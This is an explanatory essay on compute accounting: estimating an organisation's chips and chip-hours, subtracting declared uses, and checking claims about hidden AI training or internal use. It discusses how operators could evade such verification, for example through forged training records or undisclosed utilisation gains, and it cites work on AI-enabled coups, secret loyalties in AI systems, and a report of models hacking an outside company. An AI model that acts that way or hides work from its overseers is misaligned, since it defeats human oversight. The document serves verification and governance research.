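# Compute accounting as an independent check on claims about internal AI use

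## What developers and governments claim, and why compute could test it

Compute accounting is a way to check what AI developers and governments say about their own AI work. An outsider estimates how much computing power ("compute") an organisation has, subtracts the uses it has declared, and looks at what is left over. Only a large leftover leaves room for a training run, or a body of internal work, that nobody outside knows about.

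An independent check could help test claims like the one that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published in September 2026, that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the figure was 1% in March, on a scale developed by the research nonprofit Epoch AI. Anthropic added that Claude works fully autonomously in no part of the work it measured. Anthropic chose what to measure, had its own models rate how much of the work Claude led, and kept the underlying records private. The figure may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in its description of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which states that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". *When AI Builds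 AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, similarly describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

One remedy is to let an inspector in. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to redact, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is reasonable, but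 the public still has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

The same inspectors have given good reason not to rely on company reports alone. They compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public text "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had written in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The inspectors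 did not accuse Anthropic of lying, but they reached different conclusions from the ones it had published, which readers without their access could not have done.

### Chips, operations and power

An AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training is the computation that creates or changes those numbers, usually by running the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusting them slightly after each batch. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer, a piece of code, or a step in a longer task. Internal use means that a developer or government runs the model for its own work rather than to provide a product to customers.

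Both training and inference come down to simple arithmetic on a vast scale. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The usual yardstick for chips is the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022 and which can do roughly 10^15 (a million billion) such operations per second at the precision common in AI training. Other chips are faster or slower, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. No real workload reaches the theoretical peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The fraction they do reach is the utilisation. One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour, and the units fit together like this:

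FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation, an illustrative figure. The run uses 21.6 million chip-hours and performs about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so this run would be well over the threshold. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 37,000 chips over the same 90 days at the same utilisation.

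Chips also need electricity, about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A 10-megawatt data center, which draws roughly as much power as 8,000 American homes use on average, therefore holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 itself draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling bring the total for a data center full of actual H100s to somewhat above 1 kilowatt per chip. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so they need less than 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The rule is good for little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

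The same chips can serve customers in the afternoon, run the developer's own agents at night and join a training run the next week. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Making the attempts is technically inference, but its purpose is training. An observer outside the data centre cannot tell whether a chip-hour went to training or inference, or whom it served.

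### Four kinds of statement

Developers and governments make claims about the size of a training run, whether training has stopped, how much AI an organisation uses internally, and what a government runs. Compute is relevant to each claim in a different way.

Compute accounting can most directly test claims about the size of a training run, because those claims are about compute itself. But a separate CSET article points out that compute, unlike money, has no generally accepted accounting standard, and that developers who report on a final training run usually leave out the runs that came before it. Two honest companies can therefore report different totals for the same amount of work. Compute accounting could also help test claims about growth in compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's inspectors said they were confident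 that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Outsiders cannot verify this from the redacted report, but an outside estimate of Anthropic's chips could in principle support or weaken the claim.

Claims that training has stopped have become common. OpenAI announced that it had paused some training after its models hacked an outside company, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic has gone further and called for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development across many companies and countries. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that a pause by one company would merely change who leads. A company that might join a pause therefore needs to see that its rivals have joined, and at present it can see little. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic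 completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August to September and in September to October 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his call for a slower pace on September 12, during that period. He was asking the whole industry to slow down and had not promised that Anthropic would stop alone, so the company broke no promise. But an outsider could have said little at the time about whether training was going on.

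Internal use is harder to pin down because companies describe it in so many units. Anthropic's September figures include the share of research work that Claude leads (26%), a count of agents, and a split of compute. The Business Times reports that, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went to AI research, and 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures, including the capital share of spending on AI research, which would rise if companies spent more on machines relative to people. Compute accounting cannot confirm the 26% figure, which is a judgement about who did the thinking, but it can put a ceiling on the amount of AI labour. That labour uses chip-hours, so an organisation with few chip-hours unaccounted for cannot be running a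 large undeclared AI workforce.

Governments can make any of these claims about themselves, for example that they are training no frontier model of their own or that they use AI only for office work. They can also classify any evidence that would test the claims and keep out the kind of inspector that Anthropic let in. The remaining evidence is in other people's records of the governments' chips and buildings.

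### Why secret internal use worries people

The strongest motive for checking internal use comes from people who study how small groups gain power. Large undertakings such as weapons programmes, propaganda campaigns and coups have always needed many people, who can refuse, resign or call a journalist. An organisation whose AI models can do the work needs fewer of them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought build on this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that leaders of a company or state could command an AI workforce that answers only to them, plant secret loyalties in systems that others come to depend on, or keep the most capable systems for themselves.

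In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, deal with an earlier stage. They worry about a developer that uses its best model to build a better one, then uses that one in turn, and releases none of them. Competitors and governments would still judge the company by its public products while the gap between those products and its internal models widened.

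Anthropic's own forecasts give the idea some support. The Decoder describes one of the company's scenarios, in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and Anthropic believes it is on that path. Measurements have already shown a small gap of the kind that worries Stix and colleagues. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times in the documentation for a released model, while METR's inspectors estimated about 1.9, mainly because they could include models the public had not seen.

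Anthropic's researchers, however, use the models mostly as assistants, as Infobae also reports. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR's inspectors treated the answers as very weak evidence. Human review of code has become the company's bottleneck, and work that still passes through hundreds of reviewers is hard to keep secret. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI changes the world only as fast as organisations can absorb it, which is much slower than models improve in the laboratory. Hidden AI labour would not by itself give anyone control of a ministry or an army.

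The sceptics seem right that, in late 2026, the people in the loop are a real safeguard. But automation removes that safeguard, and METR's inspectors saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Compute accounting also takes years to build, and if chip sellers keep poor records now, it will be hard to work out later who bought which chips. These are reasons to start before the danger is plain, even for those who think it is remote.

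### What the law makes companies disclose

Legislators have begun to ask about internal use, but mostly in private and without numbers.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, obliges large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of that risk, which the law exempts from public-records requests.
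- New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote along Californian lines, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 its main duties have not yet begun.
- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, asks signatories to tell the European Commission's AI Office how they have used a model, including in developing other models; this report accompanies a model's release on the European market, and a model that never leaves the company can fall outside it.

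None of the three requires a company to state how many chip-hours it spends on its own work. Anthropic, which supported several of the American state laws, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role.

### Why compute is a candidate check

Compute is the hardest input to an AI model to hide. Someone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a small drive, but ten thousand chips fill a building, need a 10-megawatt power connection and give off that power as heat. Renting them also creates invoices. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the 90-day run above costs about $43 million.

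The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* sets out the argument more formally. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount needed for training has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. Large clusters are detectable, and engineers can count chips and measure their speed. Suppliers can withhold chips, unlike ideas that are already public. Chip production is also concentrated, with one company, Taiwan's TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

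Because of this concentration, parties other than the claimant hold records that can be used to check its claims. A chip designer knows what it sold and to whom, a power utility knows how much electricity it delivered, and a compute provider (a company that rents out computing power) knows who its customers are and what it billed them. A developer that wants to hide a large run has to deceive these parties or enlist them, and each has its own books, auditors and employees who might expose the run. By contrast, only Anthropic holds the records behind the 26% figure.

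The board acknowledges that smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them, and that developers can rent capacity in another country to get round controls that depend on a chip's location. It also acknowledges that instruments outsiders could attach to existing hardware, such as tamper-detecting power meters, measure energy and communication but cannot show what the computation was for. Compute evidence is therefore best for estimating whether an organisation has enough chips to be doing more than it admits, and roughly how much more.

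## Adding up compute: capacity, declared use and the unexplained remainder

In compute accounting, the verifier (whoever checks the operator's statements) first works out how many chip-hours the operator's data centers supplied over some period. The operator then lists what it used them for. The verifier checks that the listed work ran and needed as much compute as the operator says, then subtracts that compute from the total. What is left is the unexplained remainder. Even a large remainder shows only that the operator could have done undeclared work.

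In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues used "compute accounting" in a narrower sense, for estimating how much compute one customer had consumed on a particular cluster (a group of chips wired together to share work). The wider meaning comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. A cloud company that meters a customer properly has done its compute accounting in the older sense, but in the newer sense that customer's usage is only one of the amounts to add up.

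### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues took their starting point from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency asks whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For AI, Baker and colleagues turn this into four things that a verifier has to establish:

- The operator actually did the training, inference or other work that it declared.
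- That work complied with whatever rule applies, for example a requirement to test a model before deploying it widely.
- The clusters that the verifier knows about did no other large-scale work.
- The operator has no large clusters that the verifier does not know about.

Subtracting declared use from capacity shows whether known clusters could have done other work. The verifier has to check the declared work first, because an operator could otherwise account for any number of chip-hours with invented jobs. The calculation doesn't cover chips at sites the verifier doesn't know about, so the verifier has to search for those separately.

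An operator who wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that check. But Baker and colleagues note that an operator could also combine some spare hours on known chips with a small secret cluster and stay under the limit for each. They propose setting the limit for each check at, say, half the amount of compute that would be worrying overall.

Some claims can be checked without the full procedure. To check a promise to own no more than a certain number of chips, the verifier only has to search for hidden clusters and needs no information about how the chips are used. A company that says it served its customers with a certain model has to prove only that it ran that model. A claim to have stopped training is much harder to check because it covers everything the chips did. The verifier still doesn't need the details of every other job if it can establish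 that the chip-hours went to something other than training.

One way to rule out large training runs on some of the chips is to make them impractical there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry a model's text output, which is tiny, but not the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. The verifier could then leave those chips out of the sum when checking for large training runs.

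This accounting is meant for large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Below that scale, real violations are hard to tell from measurement error.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second (roughly an H100), and runs them all for 90 days. That gives 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

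The operator declares one training run of 10^26 operations. To subtract it, the verifier has to turn operations into chip-hours, and Baker and colleagues give a formula for this:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Each chip has a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour. The operations in the formula are those that the training calculation requires, and the verifier has to choose the utilisation. The choice makes a big difference:

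| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours the run explains | Share of the total | Share still to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93 million | 43% | 57% |
| 40% | 69 million | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 56 million | 26% | 74% |
| 90% | 31 million | 14% | 86% |

The facts about the operator are the same in every row, but a verifier who assumes 50% instead of 40% moves 14 million chip-hours from explained to unexplained.

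The account is in chip-hours because they are much easier to count than operations. The industry already bills in chip-hours, and an electricity meter on each server can show whether its chips were busy. Counting operations would require knowing how fast each chip was calculating, and there is no simple way to find that out, even with instruments attached to the chip.

After the training run, most of the chips' time still needs explaining. Say the operator then declares its customer traffic, research experiments and smaller training runs, and the verifier confirms enough of them to cover 85% of the total. The remaining 15% is 32 million chip-hours, equivalent to 15,000 chips running continuously for all 90 days. At 40% utilisation they could perform 4.7 × 10^25 operations. That is enough for a very large training run, at more than four times the EU's threshold and nearly half of California's.

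So the percentage of compute a verifier has accounted for means little without knowing the operator's size. To show that this operator had no room for a secret run of 10^25 operations, the verifier would have to account for about 97% of its chip-hours. For an operator with a million chips, the figure would be about 99.7%. As companies build larger clusters, verifiers have to account for a larger share of their compute to rule out a run of the same size.

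The subtraction also increases the relative error. If the verifier's chip count could be 10% too high or too low, the total is between 194 and 238 million chip-hours. The verifier has explained 184 million of them, so the remainder could be anywhere from 11 to 54 million, a fivefold range. This is a bigger problem for outsiders, who have to estimate the number of chips, than for an inspector who can count them on site.

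### Choosing a utilisation figure

Utilisation is the least reliable number in the formula. Baker and colleagues say it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and how engineers have set up the job. It also has two definitions, and confusing them gives the wrong answer.

The two definitions differ because chips often do the same calculation twice. In training, the model processes a batch of data, and then the software works backwards through the calculation to find how to adjust each of the model's numbers. This backward pass needs intermediate results from the first pass. Fetching them from memory can be slower than calculating them again, so engineers often recalculate them. Model FLOP counts a repeated operation once, while hardware FLOP counts it every time the chip performs it.

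If recalculation adds a quarter to the work, chips that reach 50% utilisation in hardware FLOP reach only 40% in model FLOP. If the operator declares 10^26 model FLOP and the verifier mistakenly uses the 50% figure to convert this to chip-hours, about 14 million chip-hours are left unexplained, equivalent to roughly 6,400 chips for the whole period, even though neither side has lied.

Even with the right definition, the verifier does not know the operator's true utilisation, so a cautious verifier assumes that it is very high. Suppose the operator declares 3.1 × 10^26 operations, which at 40% utilisation would fill all of its chips' time. If its engineers had secretly reached 50%, they could finish the declared work in 80% of the time and use the rest for a hidden run of 7.8 × 10^25 operations. A verifier who assumed 40% would see no remainder.

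A verifier who insists on high utilisation raises the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the test flags an operator that did nothing undeclared. If this operator ran at 40% utilisation and declared everything, a verifier who assumed 50% could explain only 80% of its chip-hours. The other 20% would look like 20,000 chips doing undeclared work.

Inference makes the unexplained remainder harder to interpret, because operators sometimes have good reasons to run chips inefficiently, such as answering customers quickly. Suppose 20,000 chips serve customers at 5% utilisation. A verifier who assumes 40% would calculate that this work needed only 2,500 chips and ask what the other 17,500 were doing.

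Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce false alarms. The verifier could assume the best utilisation that competent engineers achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, using data from similar work on similar clusters. It could also help the operator run its chips more efficiently, perhaps with compensation. That would mean giving technical knowledge to a possible rival, but they think the gains would be limited because training runs commonly reach about 50% utilisation already. I find the first proposal more convincing, since the second is hard to imagine between the United States and China.

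Rival governments would probably not accept that kind of help from each other.

The verifier can also estimate how many operations the chips physically performed, for instance from power readings, and compare that with the declared model FLOP, without guessing the utilisation. The verifier must then decide how much recalculation to allow. Allowing none is the strictest rule, but it would force honest developers to train less efficiently. Inference normally involves no recalculation, so this approach suits inference better than training.

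Some remainders will be ambiguous whatever the verifier assumes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the facility in question, then use more intrusive methods, and demand that the operator switch off its clusters only in extreme cases. That works for an inspector with a right to ask questions, but an outside researcher has no such right and can only publish a range.

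### What belongs on the list

The formula's figure for declared operations depends on the counting rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for laws that apply above a certain cost or amount of compute.

Their main principle is that developers should count all the compute they use on a project. A narrow count can leave out multiplications by zero, which the chips perform even though the result does not strictly need them. It can also leave out the compute used to create training data, to train a larger "teacher" model from which the final model learns, or to try versions that the developer later abandoned. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure did not include the training of R1, another DeepSeek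 model from which V3 had partly learned.

They make two exceptions. The first covers open models and datasets that developers get free from others, because anyone can use them and it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them. A developer's own recent releases, for example from the previous six months, should still count. Otherwise it could publish a half-trained model and continue training it with the count restarted at zero. The second covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, because a law that counted this work would discourage it. Developers would have to justify both exemptions in a report that auditors can check, because companies are tempted to label ordinary improvements as safety work.

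The remaining, more administrative principles let developers use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, and require them to itemise their reports. Cost and compute should have separate thresholds, because a developer can trade one for the other, for example by replacing expensive human-written data with cheap machine-generated data that takes a lot of compute to produce. Regulators should update the thresholds and standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

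The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies set up, had earlier recommended a narrower count that includes only the end-to-end training of the final model and leaves out recalculation and abandoned versions. Casper and colleagues see these exclusions as loopholes. The industry's view has some merit if the aim is to judge a model's capability, since an abandoned experiment may have contributed little to it.

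The narrower count does not work for compute accounting, though, because the abandoned experiment still used chips. If the operator leaves it off the list, its compute falls into the unexplained remainder and looks like a secret run. The same is true of the safety work that Casper and colleagues exempt. A law might sensibly exempt that work from a threshold, but a verifier who left it out would wrongly suspect that the chips used for it had been hidden.

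An operator therefore needs two kinds of account, one for each model and one for its chips. Their totals will differ. The compute used to generate data that a developer buys from another company counts towards the model, although the seller's chips supplied it. Customer traffic uses the operator's chips but does not count towards the development of any model.

### Checking that declared work really ran

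An operator can hide real chip-hours by declaring the same number of false ones. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to overstate declared use. The operator can claim to have run a job more often than it did, submit code full of calculations that its chips never performed, or declare inference whose output it could predict without running the whole model. Checking for duplicate jobs deals with the repeated claims, and asking for the model's intermediate results makes shortcuts in inference harder. Code with unused calculations is the hardest to catch.

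#### Re-running samples

The most direct check is to re-run some of the work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early version, in which software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the AI model in the chip's memory. The developer would record the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose chips at random and check that re-running the recorded training reproduces the saved copies. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the training between randomly chosen pairs of consecutive intermediate versions. For inference, the verifier would re-run a random sample of requests.

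Random sampling keeps the number of records that must be re-run small. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, however many records there are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records. If the operator had invented 15% of its records, 20 checks would give the same chance. These figures assume that re-running a false record shows that it is false, which is hard to ensure.

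One difficulty is that rerunning honestly declared work does not always give exactly the same result. Chips round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers, which can vary. Some models use only a few of their internal parts for each request, and the choice of parts can depend on which other requests arrive at the same moment. Baker and colleagues think that operators can make inference exactly repeatable, for example by fixing the random choices, recording which requests ran together and using whole-number arithmetic. Operators would also have to store customers' requests, which would add only about 0.01% to the cost but may conflict with data protection rules and some AI companies' "zero data retention" options.

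A dishonest developer could also forge its training records. It could join records of different training runs, and random samples would rarely include the points where they meet. It could also arrange its data so that a fake record leads to the right result. The main defences are to require a random starting point and a random order of data, and to check that each intermediate version of the model has memorised the data it saw most recently. Researchers have run only limited experiments with these defences, and a random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

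The verifier also needs somewhere to do the re-running. The developer will not let its model leave its control, and the verifier will not trust results from the developer's own machines. The answer is a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

#### Signed receipts from chips

A chip can also provide evidence of what software it ran. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how this works in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When software loads, the hardware calculates its hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the software is altered. The chip signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and anyone can check the signature.

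These receipts are already in commercial use, unlike most of the tools here. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the company Tinfoil use them to convince customers that nobody can read their data, and Nvidia's H100 has a mode that supports them. But a receipt shows only which software the chip loaded, so someone still has to read the software to find out what it does. Frontier models are also too large for a single protected area. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is auditing the hardware itself.

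A further gap for compute accounting is that a receipt for one job does not show that the chip ran no other jobs without receipts. Baker and colleagues outline chips that would always produce receipts, which their owners could not delete, but nobody has built such a system at scale. They also doubt the security of current hardware. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Chip design flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

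*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor that would monitor everything going in and out. Many of these processors together could certify a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" without revealing the exact number. That is almost exactly what compute accounting needs, but the paper says that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

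#### Fingerprints of network traffic

Network traffic provides a third kind of evidence. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that sits on every connection between a data center and the outside world. It gives the verifier hashes of all the traffic, from which the verifier cannot read the contents, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show in a secure facility that its declared work generated it. If the operator changed the data, the hashes would no longer match.

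The device also has to stop an operator from hiding information in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their address labels, so it rewrites both. Both sides can watch what the device sends to the verifier by splitting the light in an optical fibre, so neither needs to trust the other's processors. The device is so far only a design, but its designers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

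Because of where the device sits, it does not stop an operator from running a secret job, but it makes the results hard to get out. This is often just as good, because a secret model is of little use if neither the model nor its output can leave the building. The method also relies on guards and inspections to make sure there is no other cable.

Devices inside the data center could observe the work more directly, but the connections between individual chips carry about a terabyte of data per second and are very difficult to tap. Connections between servers carry roughly a tenth of that, which would still fill a one-terabyte hard drive in about ten seconds, so the verifier would have to keep only small samples. Baker and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

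In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, Cankaya argues that neither the total FLOP of a model nor the split between training and inference would catch covert AI development, and that a verifier needs evidence of every pass through a model. The case he finds hardest is an operator that uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which no total would reveal. He is right about treaties that ban particular uses, but a small enough unexplained remainder would still show that an operator could not have hidden a large training run, whatever else the chips were doing.

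Cankaya also points out that, with every tool here, a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every failure as cheating, but operators have little reason not to cheat if they can pass off every failure as a bug. He recommends testing extensively beforehand to find out how often honest systems fail, and agreeing on a procedure for tracing the cause of a failure.

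#### What a verifier could use now

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of research before they can be used, but the simple ones do not. Inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras immediately, if operators let them in. Engineers can already calculate how many operations a training run needs from the design of the model and the amount of data, or measure them with standard software. Operators that bill or schedule work by the chip-hour already keep records of who used what. Whistleblowing and staff interviews also need no new technology.

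This would be enough for a rough account of a company that cooperates, as Anthropic did with METR's inspectors, but not of an operator willing to forge its records, because the tools for catching forgeries are mostly still proposals.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Shavit modelled his proposal on nuclear verification. The same centrifuges can produce uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how they are arranged and how long they run, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, the IAEA checks that countries stick to peaceful uses. Compute accounting also resembles nuclear bookkeeping, in which a plant records the material it had, received and sent away, and inspectors compare the balance with what they find on site.

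The comparison fails at several points, most importantly because uranium lasts and can be measured again later. Baker and colleagues note that when the IAEA finds something ambiguous, it often has the plant's whole inventory remeasured, which is slow and expensive. Inspectors can recount chips but not the chip-hours already used, so they cannot find out in December what the chips did in September unless someone recorded it at the time.

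Cankaya and colleagues point out that computing power has far more ordinary uses than fissile material. Weapons-grade uranium is suspicious in itself, whereas 100,000 busy chips are not. A nuclear inspector can therefore learn a lot by locating the material, but an AI inspector who has found every chip still has to determine what each one was doing.

A declaration of AI work is also more sensitive than a nuclear one. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A full declaration of AI work would include the models, data and code that make up most of a company's value, which is why many proposals rely on hashes and secure facilities. Stolen plutonium also has to be kept somewhere, while anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it without leaving a trace. Shavit accepts that his system could not stop a model from spreading once a secret training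 run had produced it.

Finally, the amount of material needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes, but the compute needed for a model of a given ability keeps falling as developers find better methods. Chips are also becoming faster and more numerous. A verifier who can safely ignore a remainder of 32 million chip-hours one year may therefore have to investigate the same remainder a few years later. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification cannot keep a capability out of reach indefinitely, and can at best oversee the most advanced models while others prepare for those capabilities to spread.

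## Chip sales records and registries

An outsider who cannot count an operator's chips has to infer the number from what chip makers report about production and sales. Those reports show roughly how many AI chips exist and which companies own most of them. They contain little information about individual chips, so many proposals for AI agreements include a chip registry, which would record who owns each AI chip and where it is.

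### How many chips exist

Few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC makes the logic wafers, the silicon discs carrying the circuits that do the calculations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to those circuits. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. The supply of these parts limits how many AI chips the world can have, apart from those China makes for itself.

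Packaging and memory supplies limit how many AI chips could be made secretly much more tightly than the supply of logic wafers does. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones, PCs and other products also use them. A secret batch of AI chips could easily be hidden in the other 89%. But the same four companies took 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, even after TSMC had expanded capacity, and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, which left little for anyone else.

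Sales figures give an estimate of the number of chips. Nvidia, which sells most of them, reported $102.3 billion of revenue from computing hardware in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales splits such revenue among Nvidia's chip models, with the help of Nvidia's statements to investors, and uses prices to work out how many of each it sold. The year's revenue corresponds to 3.4 million chips at an illustrative average price of $30,000 and 4.1 million at $25,000, so a $5,000 error in the price changes the count by almost 700,000 chips.

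In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, most of the 90% intervals for sales estimates span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable because Nvidia has disclosed shipments of its main chips. The figures for Amazon's own chips are the least reliable.

Epoch AI checks its chip sales estimates against the supply of parts. It calculates how much memory and packaging the chips must have used and compares that with estimates of what the factories produced. If the chips needed more than the world's supply, the sales estimate would have to be wrong. For 2025, Epoch AI's *FAQ* on components puts the chance that estimated use exceeds estimated supply at around 5% for memory and near zero for packaging.

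The component supply left over after counting known chips is only a rough guide to unknown chips, because it reflects purchases by other designers, idle capacity, stockpiles and modelling errors. It can still reveal large movements. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers' chips left about 38% of high-bandwidth memory unaccounted for, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before new export controls.

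### Who owns them

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

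These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the world total at the end of 2025 as roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Other figures from Epoch AI also add up to the 15.7 million. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the total, which is about 14.3 million. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, adds about 850,000, and xAI adds about 550,000.

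Epoch AI estimated who owns Nvidia's chips mostly by dividing up Nvidia's revenue, not by following the chips to their owners. Nvidia tells investors only what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, usually about half. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for ownership combines this share with analysts' estimates for each company and checks the results against what the companies spend on equipment. For 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%. It then raises these companies' chip counts by 3–6%, because large buyers probably get a discount.

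Nvidia sells many chips to companies that build servers, so even it has to use purchase orders, product specifications and other data to estimate who its final customers are.

Epoch AI had better evidence for CoreWeave, which disclosed that it ended 2024 with 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity. From the growth in both figures since 2023, Epoch AI calculated that each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment needed about 1,470 watts. Using this figure and estimates for newer chips, it converted the 850 megawatts that CoreWeave reported at the end of 2025 into about 497,000 chips, equal to 781,000 H100s. At typical rental prices, these chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported. The 850,000 above includes chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed.

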